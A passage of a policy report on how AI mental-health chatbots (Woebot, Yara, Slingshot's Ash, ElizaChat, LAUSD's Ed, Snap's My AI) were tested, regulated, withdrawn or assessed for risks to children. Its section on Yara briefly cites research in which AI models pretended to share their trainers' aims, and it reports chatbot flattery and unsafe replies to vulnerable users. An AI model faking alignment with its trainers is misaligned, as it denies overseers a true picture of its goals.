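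The first classifier flagged 17 of the 81 people at least once in two weeks, although the trial excluded anyone who was planning suicide or had attempted it in the past year. Some of these flags were probably false alarms, but a developer who screens out people at risk should still expect some crises among those who remain. The company monitored for adverse events during the trial but read the replies only after it ended, so nobody could have corrected a bad reply in time. The Dartmouth team supervised Therabot more closely.

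The generative version's benefit over two weeks was modest. It correctly reflected users' problems back to them 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version, but the two groups of users were about equally satisfied.

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health told its users in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June. Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She said this was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. Nine people stayed on to build something new that would avoid the FDA.

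Woebot Health seems to have closed the app because it had no affordable way to produce the evidence that its planned treatments needed. The FDA did not order the closure, and the app had run for eight years without authorisation. Darcy's complaint about guidance was fair at the time, and the FDA's discussion paper came out more than a year too late to help her.

The most cautiously released of the three products went off the market for reasons that had little to do with its safety, and its makers plan to face less outside scrutiny next time. A regulator that sets a demanding gate has to consider whether a small company can afford to attempt it, because a company that can't may bypass it.

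### What Yara's founders built and why they stopped

Yara AI was much smaller. Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, founded it with Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist, and largely funded it without outside investors. Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that it had less than $1 million in funds and users in the "low thousands". The company used models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and avoided OpenAI's because Braidwood thought they were prone to flattery. It gave the chatbot strict instructions, used AI agents to monitor it, and filtered users' messages.

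After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, Yara's founders added two modes. One offered emotional support, and the other tried to move the user to human help as quickly as possible. The software had to detect a crisis before it could switch to the second mode. Lazzaro reports no trial, pass mark or error rate for this switch, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguard was inadequate or the founders lacked evidence that it worked.

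Braidwood said nothing alarming ever happened on Yara, but he was worried by the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, reports of "AI psychosis", and Anthropic research in which models pretended to share their trainers' aims. The final trigger was OpenAI's announcement that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes a LinkedIn post in which he wrote that AI is dangerous, "not just inadequate", for someone in crisis.

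That announcement reflects ChatGPT's size more than Yara's circumstances. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used 0.1% as a round figure for the share of users in a fragile state. At that rate, 3,000 users would include three such people. Yara surely had more, since people came to it for emotional support, but perhaps still few enough for a clinician to contact each one. The safeguards Lazzaro describes were all software, and a company with a few thousand users could have tried human review before giving up.

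Braidwood's deeper objection, which human review would not have answered, was that there is no clear line between wellness and clinical care, because some people don't know how ill they are and anyone can get worse. He also thought language models were bad at noticing small signs that build up over time. *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, from the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans, raises a related concern, that safeguards may erode in long conversations. A clinician reading one flagged conversation could also miss a slow decline. A short questionnaire every two weeks would catch some of these cases, and a two-person company could build one in a day.

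Yara ran out of money in July, four months before it closed. Braidwood said he was reluctant to pitch to an interested investor because of his safety concerns, and that the Illinois law made fundraising harder. He may well have closed Yara for the reasons he gave, but the choice would have been harder with two years of funding. He has since released the mode-switching software for others to use, and thinks a health system or non-profit would be better placed to run this kind of product.

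### What the Ash pilot measured

Slingshot AI had far more money than Yara. Its *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) announced total funding of $93 million and 50,000 users during 18 months of development. The company launched Ash as therapy, as the title suggests, but in slides for the FDA it called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships, which would place it among lightly regulated wellness products.

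Slingshot's own pilot, however, recruited people ill enough to need treatment. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. They released the first version of the paper in November 2025 and have since extended the follow-up to 12 months. The current version covers 299 people in the United States, whom Slingshot recruited through ads on Meta's platforms.

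| Average score | Start (299 people) | 6 weeks (217) | 12 months (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0–27) | 15.5 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Anxiety (0–21) | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

These are large falls, but the pilot had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of them Ash caused. People tend to answer an advertisement for help when they feel unusually bad, and many then improve anyway. The waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by 4.2 points on the same depression scale in eight weeks, while Ash's users improved by about 4.7 points in six weeks. The two groups differed, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure Ash's effect, but most of the improvement could have happened without Ash. About a quarter of the participants were also in psychotherapy, and 37% were taking psychiatric medication.

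The pilot also included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so anyone who gave up on Ash before then is missing. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, whose author consults for Slingshot, accepts that the first version could not support causal claims. A later study, *Healthcare Utilization* for short, compared active users with people who had registered but not used the app. It has a similar problem, since people who keep using an app may have been doing better to begin with, and its researchers also rule out a causal reading.

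In *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), active users reported better mental and physical health, and better results on acute care and work, than inactive users.

An uncontrolled pilot can still reveal some failures. If scores had risen, or few people had come back, Slingshot would have known that something was wrong. The pilot showed that many people were not getting better. Hull and colleagues classed 48% of participants as non-responders in the first version of their paper and 57% in the current version, which allows for the possibility that people stop answering questionnaires because they are not improving. Among non-responders, heavier use in a given fortnight was associated with slightly worse depression scores. Perhaps people turned to Ash more when they felt worse, or long conversations didn't help. A developer could have a person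 contact anyone who uses the app heavily for six weeks without improving.

### What the clinicians reviewed

Ash's safety software flagged 76 sessions in the first version of the pilot, or 1.02% of the total. A clinician reviewed each one and confirmed that Ash had provided details of a crisis line or emergency services. To find out how often the software missed a risk, someone would have to read the other 7,400 or so sessions. Even if they read a random sample of 300 and found no missed risks, that would only rule out a miss rate above 1%. There could still be about 74 missed sessions, nearly as many as the software flagged.

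Before the pilot's main analysis, the team also generated 1,000 replies to ten test prompts about problems such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. Another language model judged 87.7% of the replies acceptable, and the safety software blocked the rest. Slingshot said its guardrails had worked 100% of the time. In *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025), outside experts called the work an important step but said the safety tests were less comprehensive than the company suggested. Ten prompts are a small test, even with 1,000 replies. The current version improves on this by adding 90 simulated conversations of up to ten turns each, but these are short compared with the nine hours that participants in the first version spent using Ash on average.

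The pilot excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts, but Slingshot's launch announcement offered Ash to "anyone with a phone". The word "safe" in the study's title therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

All five researchers had ties to Slingshot. Three were current or former employees, one held advisory shares and one had received a research grant from the company. They state that the funders had no role in the analysis, but one of the employees prepared the data and worked on the software. These ties are a good reason for someone independent to read the unflagged sessions, though they do not make the results false.

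### Ash's withdrawal from Britain

Slingshot blocked Ash in Illinois after the state's ban and urged users there to write to their legislators, Fortune (2025) reports. The company also withdrew Ash from Britain in January 2026. Coder, a board member of the Society for Digital Mental Health, says in a slide presentation that Slingshot had talked with regulators for months and withdrew because of regulatory ambiguity, not a safety failure. Slingshot's chief executive told users there was no "clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours".

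Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, describes the British position as less ambiguous, with little room for a company to argue that its product is for wellness and therefore not a medical device. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can know that its product probably counts as a device without knowing what evidence would get it approved. BACP, a professional body for British counsellors, also complained in February that the rules on AI in mental health lacked clarity and safeguards.

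The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has not announced any enforcement action against Ash in its project updates. Its June newsletter, MHRA (2026), describes a planned sandbox for digital mental health tools, funded until autumn 2028, and a new standard for clinical evidence that will cover comparison groups and follow-up periods. The agency revised its guidance on these tools in July, according to the law firm Bristows. In the United States, Ash's website still offered round-the-clock emotional support in August, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026).

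### The harm of delay

Slingshot's best argument for release is that many of its users would otherwise get no good help. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026), users said they turned to Ash because they were ashamed or afraid of judgment, needed help immediately, or had had bad experiences with therapists. One was on a very low fixed income and could not have paid. Making such people wait two years for a trial harms them, though nobody will record that harm as an adverse event.

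The British withdrawal provided rare evidence of how losing a chatbot affects its users. *Generic AI or Nothing* reports a survey of 393 adults who had used a wellbeing chatbot shortly before it left the British market in January 2026. Coder gives the same figures for Ash and credits them to Slingshot. After the withdrawal, 27% relied mainly on general-purpose AI, 26% had no support at all, and only 13% had moved to professional care. About 60% said their access to support had worsened.

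The survey is good evidence that most users do not turn to therapists when a chatbot is withdrawn. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because where people turn for support does not show whether they were harmed. Some of the 26% may not have needed any support, and people who missed the app were probably more willing to respond.

Releasing Ash does more good than waiting only if Ash is better than what its users would otherwise do. It would have to be better than a general-purpose chatbot for the 27% who would otherwise use one, and better than nothing for the 26% who would otherwise go without. Slingshot's pilot makes neither comparison, so the company did not collect the evidence needed to support the argument against delay.

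The case for waiting is strongest for people at high risk. If thousands of mildly anxious users benefit slightly, the average score can improve even though a few suicidal users are seriously harmed. Ash's main safeguard is to recommend a crisis line, but people who said they chose Ash because they couldn't face talking to a person may not call. The clinicians checked only that Ash had supplied the number.

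Slingshot could have tested Ash properly while still helping people. It had 50,000 users before launch. If it had admitted some of them by lottery, those still waiting would have formed a comparison group. Assuming scores varied as much as in the pilot, about 190 people in each group would have been enough to detect a two-point difference in depression, and the rest could have started immediately. A smaller company with a waiting list can do the same, and can reduce the harm of delay by giving people a scripted version while clinicians read the generative replies.

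For mild problems, then, the harm of delay is a good reason to release early under supervision.

### Who could have overruled each company

| Decision | Condition written beforehand? | Who could have overruled the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot's generative trial | Yes: ethics approval, stopping guidelines and a definition of failure | The ethics board |
| Woebot's planned treatments | Yes: FDA authorisation, though without guidance on language models | The FDA |
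| Yara's closure | None reported; the founders defined a crisis only after launch | No outside body had to approve it; the clinical board was advisory |
| Ash's American release | No published pass mark | The FDA, if it treated Ash as a device, and individual states |
| Ash's British withdrawal | Device law applied, but Slingshot considered the route unclear | The British regulator |

Slingshot's pilot could not have served as a gate for the launch, because the team collected the first version's data from 15 May to 15 September 2025 and Ash went on general release on 22 July. The university ethics board treated the study as exempt from full review, and the data came from the company's routine quality checks. Slingshot may have had an internal pass mark, but any such mark would have had to rely on earlier evidence.

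Braidwood's decision to close Yara was the more cautious one, but it was no harder to reverse. If he had found an investor he trusted in August, nothing in writing would have stopped him from carrying on. He could have set a condition at launch, such as closing Yara to new users if Stott found one missed crisis in a monthly sample, and given an outside clinician on the advisory board the power to enforce it.

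## School chatbots in Utah and Los Angeles

A school district decides whether a chatbot reaches its pupils, so it can enforce a gate that a startup's founders might waive. In Utah, the state and local districts share this power over ElizaChat, a wellbeing app for teenagers that began with a small group of testers. In Los Angeles, the district unveiled an assistant called Ed at a public ceremony in March 2024. The startup AllHere had built Ed for the district's pupils. About three months later, AllHere furloughed most of its staff and the district dropped the company.

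### ElizaChat's agreement with Utah

ElizaChat, based in Lehi, Utah, was about a year old and had raised $1.5 million when it became the first company to apply to the state's AI sandbox, TechBuzz News (2024) reported that July. State officials were asking which chatbot activities require a therapist's licence, and ElizaChat wanted its chatbot to talk to teenagers about their feelings without accidentally breaking the licensing rules.

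The company and the state signed their agreement on 2 December 2024, almost eleven months before Doctronic signed its own. According to TechBuzz News, ElizaChat would start with trusted testers, including the state's AI office, and add users gradually. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent and limits on the topics the app will discuss. If the app detects a high risk, it must alert a trusted adult immediately. The company must also tell users they are talking to AI and report regularly to the state on performance, safety and outcomes.

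Starting with adults who know they are testing takes few resources and exposes no child to the worst early faults. But a good result with adults is weak evidence of how the chatbot will work with pupils, so the first school should count as a new stage, with someone reading every conversation.

Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, a summary of the deal, adds that if the app has a conversation that only a licensed therapist may have, the company has 30 days to correct it. That is reasonable legal protection, because the boundary of therapy is unclear and a startup shouldn't fail over one odd reply. But 30 days would be far too long for a safety rule. If ElizaChat gave a pupil with an eating disorder dieting advice like Tessa's, the school would want the feature turned off that afternoon, and a district can require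 that in its own contract.

Neither the state's page nor the December announcement gives a number that ElizaChat must reach before it expands. The signed agreement must limit the number of users, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists that limit among the terms every agreement has to specify, but the limit is not a performance threshold for expansion. According to the same office, Utah's later clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate before clinicians review less. The state has not publicly mentioned an equivalent for ElizaChat.

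The most useful pass mark for an app like this would be the share of pupils in danger whom it detects, but a small school pilot, like a small therapy trial, includes too few crises to measure that share well. If 2% of pupils have a crisis during a term, a 200-pupil pilot would include about four, and an app that caught all four could still have a true miss rate as high as 53%.

The time an adult takes to respond is easier to measure. An alert is useful only if somebody receives it, so a school can send a few test alerts at bad times, such as 11 pm on a Saturday. The school also has to decide in advance which adult gets which alert. If a pupil describes violence at home, the alert should not go to the parent who signed the consent form.

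### How many pupils have used it

Neither the state's page nor the education and technology press that has covered the company gives user numbers or results from Utah schools. The Office's yearly reports to the Legislature or ElizaChat's website may have figures. It is unclear whether the pilot is still running. The sandbox rules required the first term to end by December 2025 unless the state extended it, but the state's page, which is undated, describes the pilot in the present tense.

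The only public count comes from Illinois. The Record North Shore's *AI chat to support District 112 teens in pilot program* reports that a Highland Park district planned to offer ElizaChat to pupils aged 13 and 14 from 1 May, evidently in 2025. A week before the start, 10 of about 200 eligible pupils had signed up. Ten pupils are far too few to show whether the app is safe. Volunteers are also likely to differ from other pupils, and those most in need of help may be the least willing to sign up through a school email account.

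Illinois banned AI therapy that August. Whether the ban covers ElizaChat depends on what the app says to pupils, and some of what the company describes is fairly far from therapy. A pupil who is nervous about talking to her mother can rehearse with the app playing her mother. The app also asks pupils which adults they trust, and its distributor says the aim is to get them off the app and talking to people. A school could check whether this works by counting how many pupils talk to a counsellor in the month after they start using the app.

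Some pupils at a school in Hardin, Montana, deliberately told ElizaChat things they knew would alarm adults, according to Tech & Learning's *4 Tips For Using AI Chatbots For Student Mental Health Support*. Tests with invented patients would probably miss this problem. The principal thought educators could deal with it, and perhaps they can, but each false alarm takes up a counsellor's time and makes her a little more likely to dismiss the next alert. A district should record false alarms per counsellor per week and stop adding pupils when counsellors can no longer follow up every alert on the same day.

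In a press release on edCircuit, ElizaChat and its distributor said they would start with a pilot in select schools and then expand nationwide. A district that joins such a pilot should ask which pilot results would stop the expansion.

### What HB 452 requires

Utah's mental health chatbot law, HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025 and gave companies a way to offer these products without a sandbox agreement. The law, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. A disclaimer doesn't necessarily exempt a product. Scripted products are exempt, so the law would not have covered the original Tessa, but it probably would have covered the version with generated replies.

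The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first conversation, after any seven-day gap in use, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or messages. It may share health information with a contractor if the chatbot needs that contractor to function, but both companies must then follow federal health privacy rules as if those rules applied to them. A startup that sends pupils' messages to another company's model therefore needs a suitable contract with that company. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation.

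All of that is compulsory. The part of the law that most resembles a gate is optional. A company has an affirmative defence, meaning a defence that it must prove itself, if the state accuses it of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the professional licensing law. To use it, the company must have written a safety policy, filed it with the state, and been following all of it at the time of the alleged violation. The policy has to state what the chatbot is for and what it can't do, and describe 15 procedures. Among other things, these must:

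- involve licensed therapists in development and review
- test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards
- identify foreseeable harms and let users report them
- respond in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- provide for regular, objective reviews, which may be internal
- put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit

The statute limits the defence to two subsections of the licensing law, although the National Law Review describes it more broadly as a defence against violations of HB 452. A filed policy therefore does not excuse a company that sells pupils' data or protect a company if an injured pupil's family sues for negligence.

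To use the defence, a company has to file its policy, but no official has to approve it. The company may file revisions but doesn't have to, even if it changes the model. Because a company loses the defence if it breaks any part of its own policy, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise as little as the 15 headings allow. For example, a startup that promises weekly tests and misses one is worse off than one that promised to test "regularly". Schools can correct for this by asking for the filed policy and putting any missing numbers, such as how often the company must test, in the contract. They also have to add a parental consent requirement, because HB 452 has no special rules for children.

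### Testing a chatbot against a therapist

Under HB 452, the tests in the safety policy must ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" to its users than a licensed therapist's patients face in therapy. Slingshot's case for releasing Ash was that many of its users would otherwise get no good help. That argument doesn't count under Utah's standard, which requires the chatbot to be as safe as a licensed therapist even for a pupil whose school has no counsellor.

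The statute does not specify how risky therapy is, so a small company would have to measure the risk of both therapy and its chatbot. It could take realistic messages from teenagers, have licensed therapists answer some and the chatbot answer others, and ask different therapists to mark the unsafe replies without knowing who wrote them.

Read literally, "no greater" leaves no margin for error. About 97 times in 100, a chatbot exactly as safe as the therapists would fail a conventional statistical test of whether it was safer, however many replies the company collected. So the company has to choose a margin and justify it. If therapists and the chatbot both write unsafe replies 2% of the time, and the company wants to rule out a gap of one percentage point, it needs about 4,100 replies from each (2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 10.5 / 0.01²). At three minutes a reply, the therapists would spend 205 hours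 writing. With a margin of three points, about 460 replies from each would be enough, but a chatbot that passed might write unsafe replies 5% of the time, which is hard to describe as no greater risk than the therapists' 2%.

Counting bad replies also leaves out whether they are corrected afterwards. A therapist who says something clumsy can see the patient's face and correct the mistake, or phone her the next day. A chatbot usually can't, so the same bad sentence may be riskier coming from software.

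A company with two employees would do better to narrow the product. Far fewer of the app's replies can do serious harm if it hands any conversation that mentions self-harm, abuse or eating disorders to a person, and otherwise helps pupils plan conversations and cope with exams. The company can then spend its testing budget on checking whether the handover works. It still needs a therapist on contract, but HB 452 sets no minimum hours.

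The defence requires documentation of the training data, which suppliers may not disclose to startups that rent their models. A startup can record its own prompts and examples, name the exact model and keep whatever the supplier has published, but it is uncertain whether that would satisfy a regulator.

### Ed and the collapse of AllHere

AllHere, a startup in Boston, built Ed, an animated talking sun meant to reduce absences and increase pupils' engagement. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) dates the launch event to 20 March 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom and Mayor Karen Bass attended. According to LA School Report, the Los Angeles district has more than 500,000 pupils and planned to begin with the 100 schools it had identified as its lowest-performing.

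Ed's rollout was staged, like ElizaChat's, but it started much bigger. At 500 pupils a school, the first stage would have covered 50,000 children. It also offered a new product to the pupils whom bad help could harm most. They also stood to benefit most, which is a reason to start with them, but the case for doing so is stronger once somebody has tried the product on a few hundred pupils elsewhere.

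In June 2024, AllHere's founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left the company, which furloughed most of its employees. The district had paid $3 million under a contract worth $6 million, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). It disconnected the chatbot, Ed, which Government Technology says never fully launched. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September. *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege* (Fittes, 2024) reports that the district said it owned the tool. Ownership is not much use to a district without people who know how to run the chatbot. In November, the district still hoped to salvage Ed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024).

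Those events are not seriously disputed, but the rest of the story is mostly allegations. Gizmodo describes a report by the education news site The 74 that a whistleblower was concerned Ed was leaking pupils' data. No regulator or court appears to have made a finding on this. It is a serious claim about a product for children, but the collapse neither proves nor disproves it, because a company can go bankrupt whether or not it handles data well.

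In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, accusing her of deceiving investors, not of building an unsafe chatbot. She was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case in April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, but Education Week (2026) reported in March 2026 that she had pleaded not guilty. No report of a verdict has followed.

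In February 2026, the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, and a home belonging to Debra Kerr, a consultant who had helped sell AllHere's technology to the district. Carvalho resigned in June. The authorities have not explained the investigation or accused him of a crime, and he has denied any role in choosing AllHere. LA School Report found an invitation to a meeting between AllHere and district leaders five months before the board voted on the contract, but could not confirm that the meeting took place.

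### Checking the supplier

Smith-Griffin may be acquitted, but AllHere still ran out of staff within about three months of its biggest launch. A gate that tested only Ed's answers would have missed this. Losing staff is a safety problem because every arrangement for supervising a chatbot depends on paid people. If a company like ElizaChat furloughed its staff on a Friday, the app might keep running all weekend with nobody maintaining the alerts.

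Utah checks for this before it signs anything. Two of its five conditions for entering the sandbox are that the company has the technical skill to run the product responsibly and enough money to meet its obligations during the test. A district can do the same, but the case against Smith-Griffin suggests that it shouldn't rely on documents from the founder. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* sets out what she allegedly told potential investors in spring 2021:

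| Alleged claim | What prosecutors say was true | A check that a school could make |
|---|---|---|
| About $3.7 million in revenue in 2020 | About $11,000 | Get accounts directly from the auditor |
| About $2.5 million in cash | About $494,000 | Get a letter directly from the bank |
| Customers included the New York City and Atlanta school systems | No contract with either | Phone both districts |

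Prosecutors also say she set up a fake email account for AllHere's outside financial consultant and used it to send false documents to her largest investor. The school should therefore look up the auditor's and the bank's contact details itself. These checks would take perhaps a day. Nobody has alleged that she gave Los Angeles the same figures, which date from well before Ed's launch, but calling the customers a supplier claims to have, such as New York in this case, would be a sensible precaution with any supplier.

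A cash balance is easier to judge as months of operation. If a startup spends $100,000 a month, $2.5 million lasts about two years and $494,000 lasts less than five months, which is not enough for a school year. The contract can require the company to report its cash every month, name two people who can each run the system, and tell the school within a day if either leaves or the company misses payroll. Either event should pause new sign-ups. The school also needs its own off switch and a copy of the list of pupils under observation, so that its counsellors can take over.

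Strict financial tests would shut out most small developers, including some with good products. A school can avoid this by limiting the pilot to a size the company can support. A two-person firm with four months of cash would be a poor choice for 100 schools, but it might be a reasonable one for 30 pupils over one term if the school pays for each month after it ends and has a counsellor who could see all 30 if the app shut down.

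### Whether schools will refuse

Schools can enforce a gate, but many lack counsellors and psychologists, and a district with no other support to offer will find it hard to switch off an AI mental health app. Education Week (2026) reported in May that such apps could be a useful resource for these schools. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for children, told the publication that the apps "can't be the only part" of pupils' support.

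Senior officials may also have publicly endorsed the product. Carvalho heavily promoted Ed, and the superintendent in Highland Park called ElizaChat "revolutionary" before his pilot began, so neither was well placed to judge afterwards whether the product had failed. A school psychologist who had no part in the purchase would be better placed to decide, provided that she can stop the product without the superintendent's approval.

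In September 2026, Los Angeles blocked all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that this surprised parents and the school board. The ban shows that a district can quickly and easily enforce a decision on devices it controls. But it applies equally to careful and careless products, and pupils can still open a chatbot on their own phones. Merod (2026) reports in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* that the ban covers the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policies. The review could produce a deployment gate if it sets out what evidence a product needs before the district unblocks it. Otherwise, the district will have to decide next summer under pressure from parents, teachers and suppliers, without an agreed standard for rejecting products.

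## Children's design codes and the risk assessment before launch

Data protection law applies wherever children use a chatbot, while a school district can block it only on the devices the district controls. In Britain, a developer must assess the risks to children in writing before handling any child's data. California passed a similar requirement in 2022, but federal courts have blocked it as a probable violation of free speech. The American rules in force mostly cover parental consent, security and design features.

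### Who the Children's Code covers

The Children's Code is a set of 15 standards from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. It applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, whatever age limit their terms of service set. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law, though breaking a standard is not an offence in itself. The ICO can fine a company up to £8.7 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a missing or inadequate risk assessment.

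The Code covers general wellbeing apps but not apps that specifically counsel children, because the Data Protection Act 2018, which required the ICO to write the Code, excludes "preventive or counselling services". The UK GDPR, the general data protection law, still requires the developer of a counselling app to assess the risks.

Four of the ICO's 15 standards can work as deployment gates: the child's best interests, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), age-appropriate application and default settings. The other 11, listed in ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), are transparency, detrimental use of data, keeping to published policies, data minimisation, data sharing, geolocation, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques, connected toys, and online tools for exercising data rights. ICO's *Standards of age appropriate design* tells companies to build all 15 into the original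 design and later upgrades, so a change like Tessa's would call for another review.

### The standards that can delay a launch

The ICO's *Code standards* says that the best interests of the child should be "a primary consideration" in design. The phrase comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020). It is too vague to be a gate criterion, but a developer can make it more useful by listing each use of a child's data and who benefits from it. For example, a notification at 11 pm that brings a lonely 13-year-old back to the chatbot improves the company's retention figures. Unless the developer has evidence that the notification also helps the child, they should remove it before launch.

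Under the standard on age-appropriate application, a company either establishes users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks, or applies the Code's protections to everyone. Age checks cost money and are sometimes wrong, so treating every user as a child will often be cheaper for a startup. This approach works well for a homework helper but badly for a product with adult content.

Default settings must give high privacy unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason otherwise. This is the easiest of the four to test. A tester installs the app on a clean phone, signs up as a 13-year-old and notes what is already switched on, such as location or permission to reuse the child's messages. The company delays the launch if anything is on without a written reason.

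### What the assessment must contain

Article 35(7) of the UK GDPR requires a DPIA to contain four things:

1. a systematic description of what the company will do with people's data, and why
2. an assessment of whether that is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
4. the measures the company will take against those risks.

A supervised pilot with real children counts as processing their data, so the DPIA must be completed before the pilot starts. Testing with invented cases can begin earlier because it involves no child's data.

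A pilot also raises a privacy problem, because a clinician who reads every conversation sees what children thought they were telling a machine. The founders have to justify this in the DPIA, tell the children and their parents, and limit who sees the transcripts. Reading every conversation is easy to justify for an untested chatbot, but harder once the product has a long clean record and reading a sample might be enough.

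If the assessment indicates a high risk that the company cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the ICO before going ahead. The ICO then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in a complex case, and it can forbid the processing. But the company rates its own risks, so a founder can avoid this review, and a delay that may last three months, by rating a high risk as medium. It would help to have someone outside the company do the rating.

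Very small firms are not exempt from any of this. Since 5 February 2026 they have also had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when choosing technical safeguards, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for small businesses in Northern Ireland. The guide points to the ICO's free self-assessment tools, and the Code includes a DPIA template. For a simple product, a founder could probably fill in the template in two or three days if she already knows what her model's supplier does with the data, but many founders will have to find that out first.

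### Snap's five assessments

The best British example of a regulator enforcing these duties on a chatbot is the case of Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat. Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI, a chatbot running on OpenAI's technology, for paying UK subscribers on 27 February. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) dates the first DPIA to 24 February, three days before that launch. Snap released the chatbot to all UK users on 19 April and met the ICO to discuss it the next day.

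Snap sometimes releases features to subscribers first to see how its keenest users respond. For My AI, its experimental chatbot, this first stage was the wrong group because it had a larger share of children than the general release. About 35.5% of daily users before the general release were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 13% of monthly users in April, when everyone could use it.

The ICO opened an investigation in June 2023 and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. It proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had confirmed in writing that a revised DPIA complied with the law. Snap submitted the fifth version of its DPIA on 22 November. In May 2024, the ICO accepted that version and closed the case.

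| Part of the assessment | What the ICO criticised in the earlier versions | What it accepted in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Unclear how Snap used messages for advertising and personalisation | The types of data, the purposes and each step of the processing |
| Necessity | No account of how generative AI changed what people might share | A comparison with search engines and other online services |
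| Risks | One-word ratings without reasons | Reasons for each of seven risks, with a separate analysis for ages 13–17 |
| Measures | No measures specific to teenagers in the first two versions | Age-based instructions to the model, a notice written for teenagers and information for parents |

The first four versions of Snap's risk assessment all rated the remaining risk to teenagers "high" and marked it as accepted. Given that rating, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. If it had done so on 24 February, a reply taking eight weeks would have come on 21 April, two days after the general release. Snap said the rating was a mistake and its staff had concluded that the risk was "medium", and a senior executive signed a statement to that effect. The ICO accepted this but observed that nobody had noticed such an important error in four versions of a process Snap called rigorous.

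That explanation may be true, but if nobody corrected the rating through two launches, probably nobody used the document to decide whether to launch. The assessment also listed as a safeguard an on-screen notice warning users not to share sensitive information. Snap later removed that warning from the notice and gave no reason in the assessment.

The ICO never made a final finding that the early versions broke the law, and it imposed no fine. My AI had been available for nearly nine months when Snap produced an assessment that the regulator accepted. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with these risks before bringing products to market. A cynical developer could instead conclude that it can launch first and fix its risk assessment once the regulator contacts it.

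### What carries over to a startup

The ICO's notice would have been a much stronger threat to a startup whose only product is a chatbot than it was to Snap. Snap, a large company, answered through an international law firm, sent executives to a hearing and kept its main business running throughout. The startup would have had no other income if the ICO had ordered it to stop, and might not have been able to pay lawyers for the 11 months from investigation to decision.

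The duty to assess risks before launch does not depend on a company's size, and Snap resembled a startup in one respect, which is that it rented its model. With each message, Snap sent OpenAI the user's earlier messages, whether her profile put her between 13 and 17, her city if she had shared her location, and Snap's own instructions to the model. Snap then checked the reply against a list of terms before the user saw it. A two-person company that rents a model probably does something similar and can describe it on one page. If it does no advertising or profiling, it also has much less to explain than Snap did.

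In the fifth version of its risk assessment, Snap wrote down the other safeguards it had considered for each risk and why it had rejected them. A small developer who decides against having a person read every conversation should record that decision in the same way, so that someone can reopen it after an incident.

The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the risks properly, but did not endorse its conclusions. For example, the ICO made no finding on whether it was reasonable for Snap to argue that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" about what they shared with My AI than with other online services. The standard the ICO quoted, from a High Court case, is "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", so a developer can meet it and still be wrong about the risks to children.

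### California's code in court

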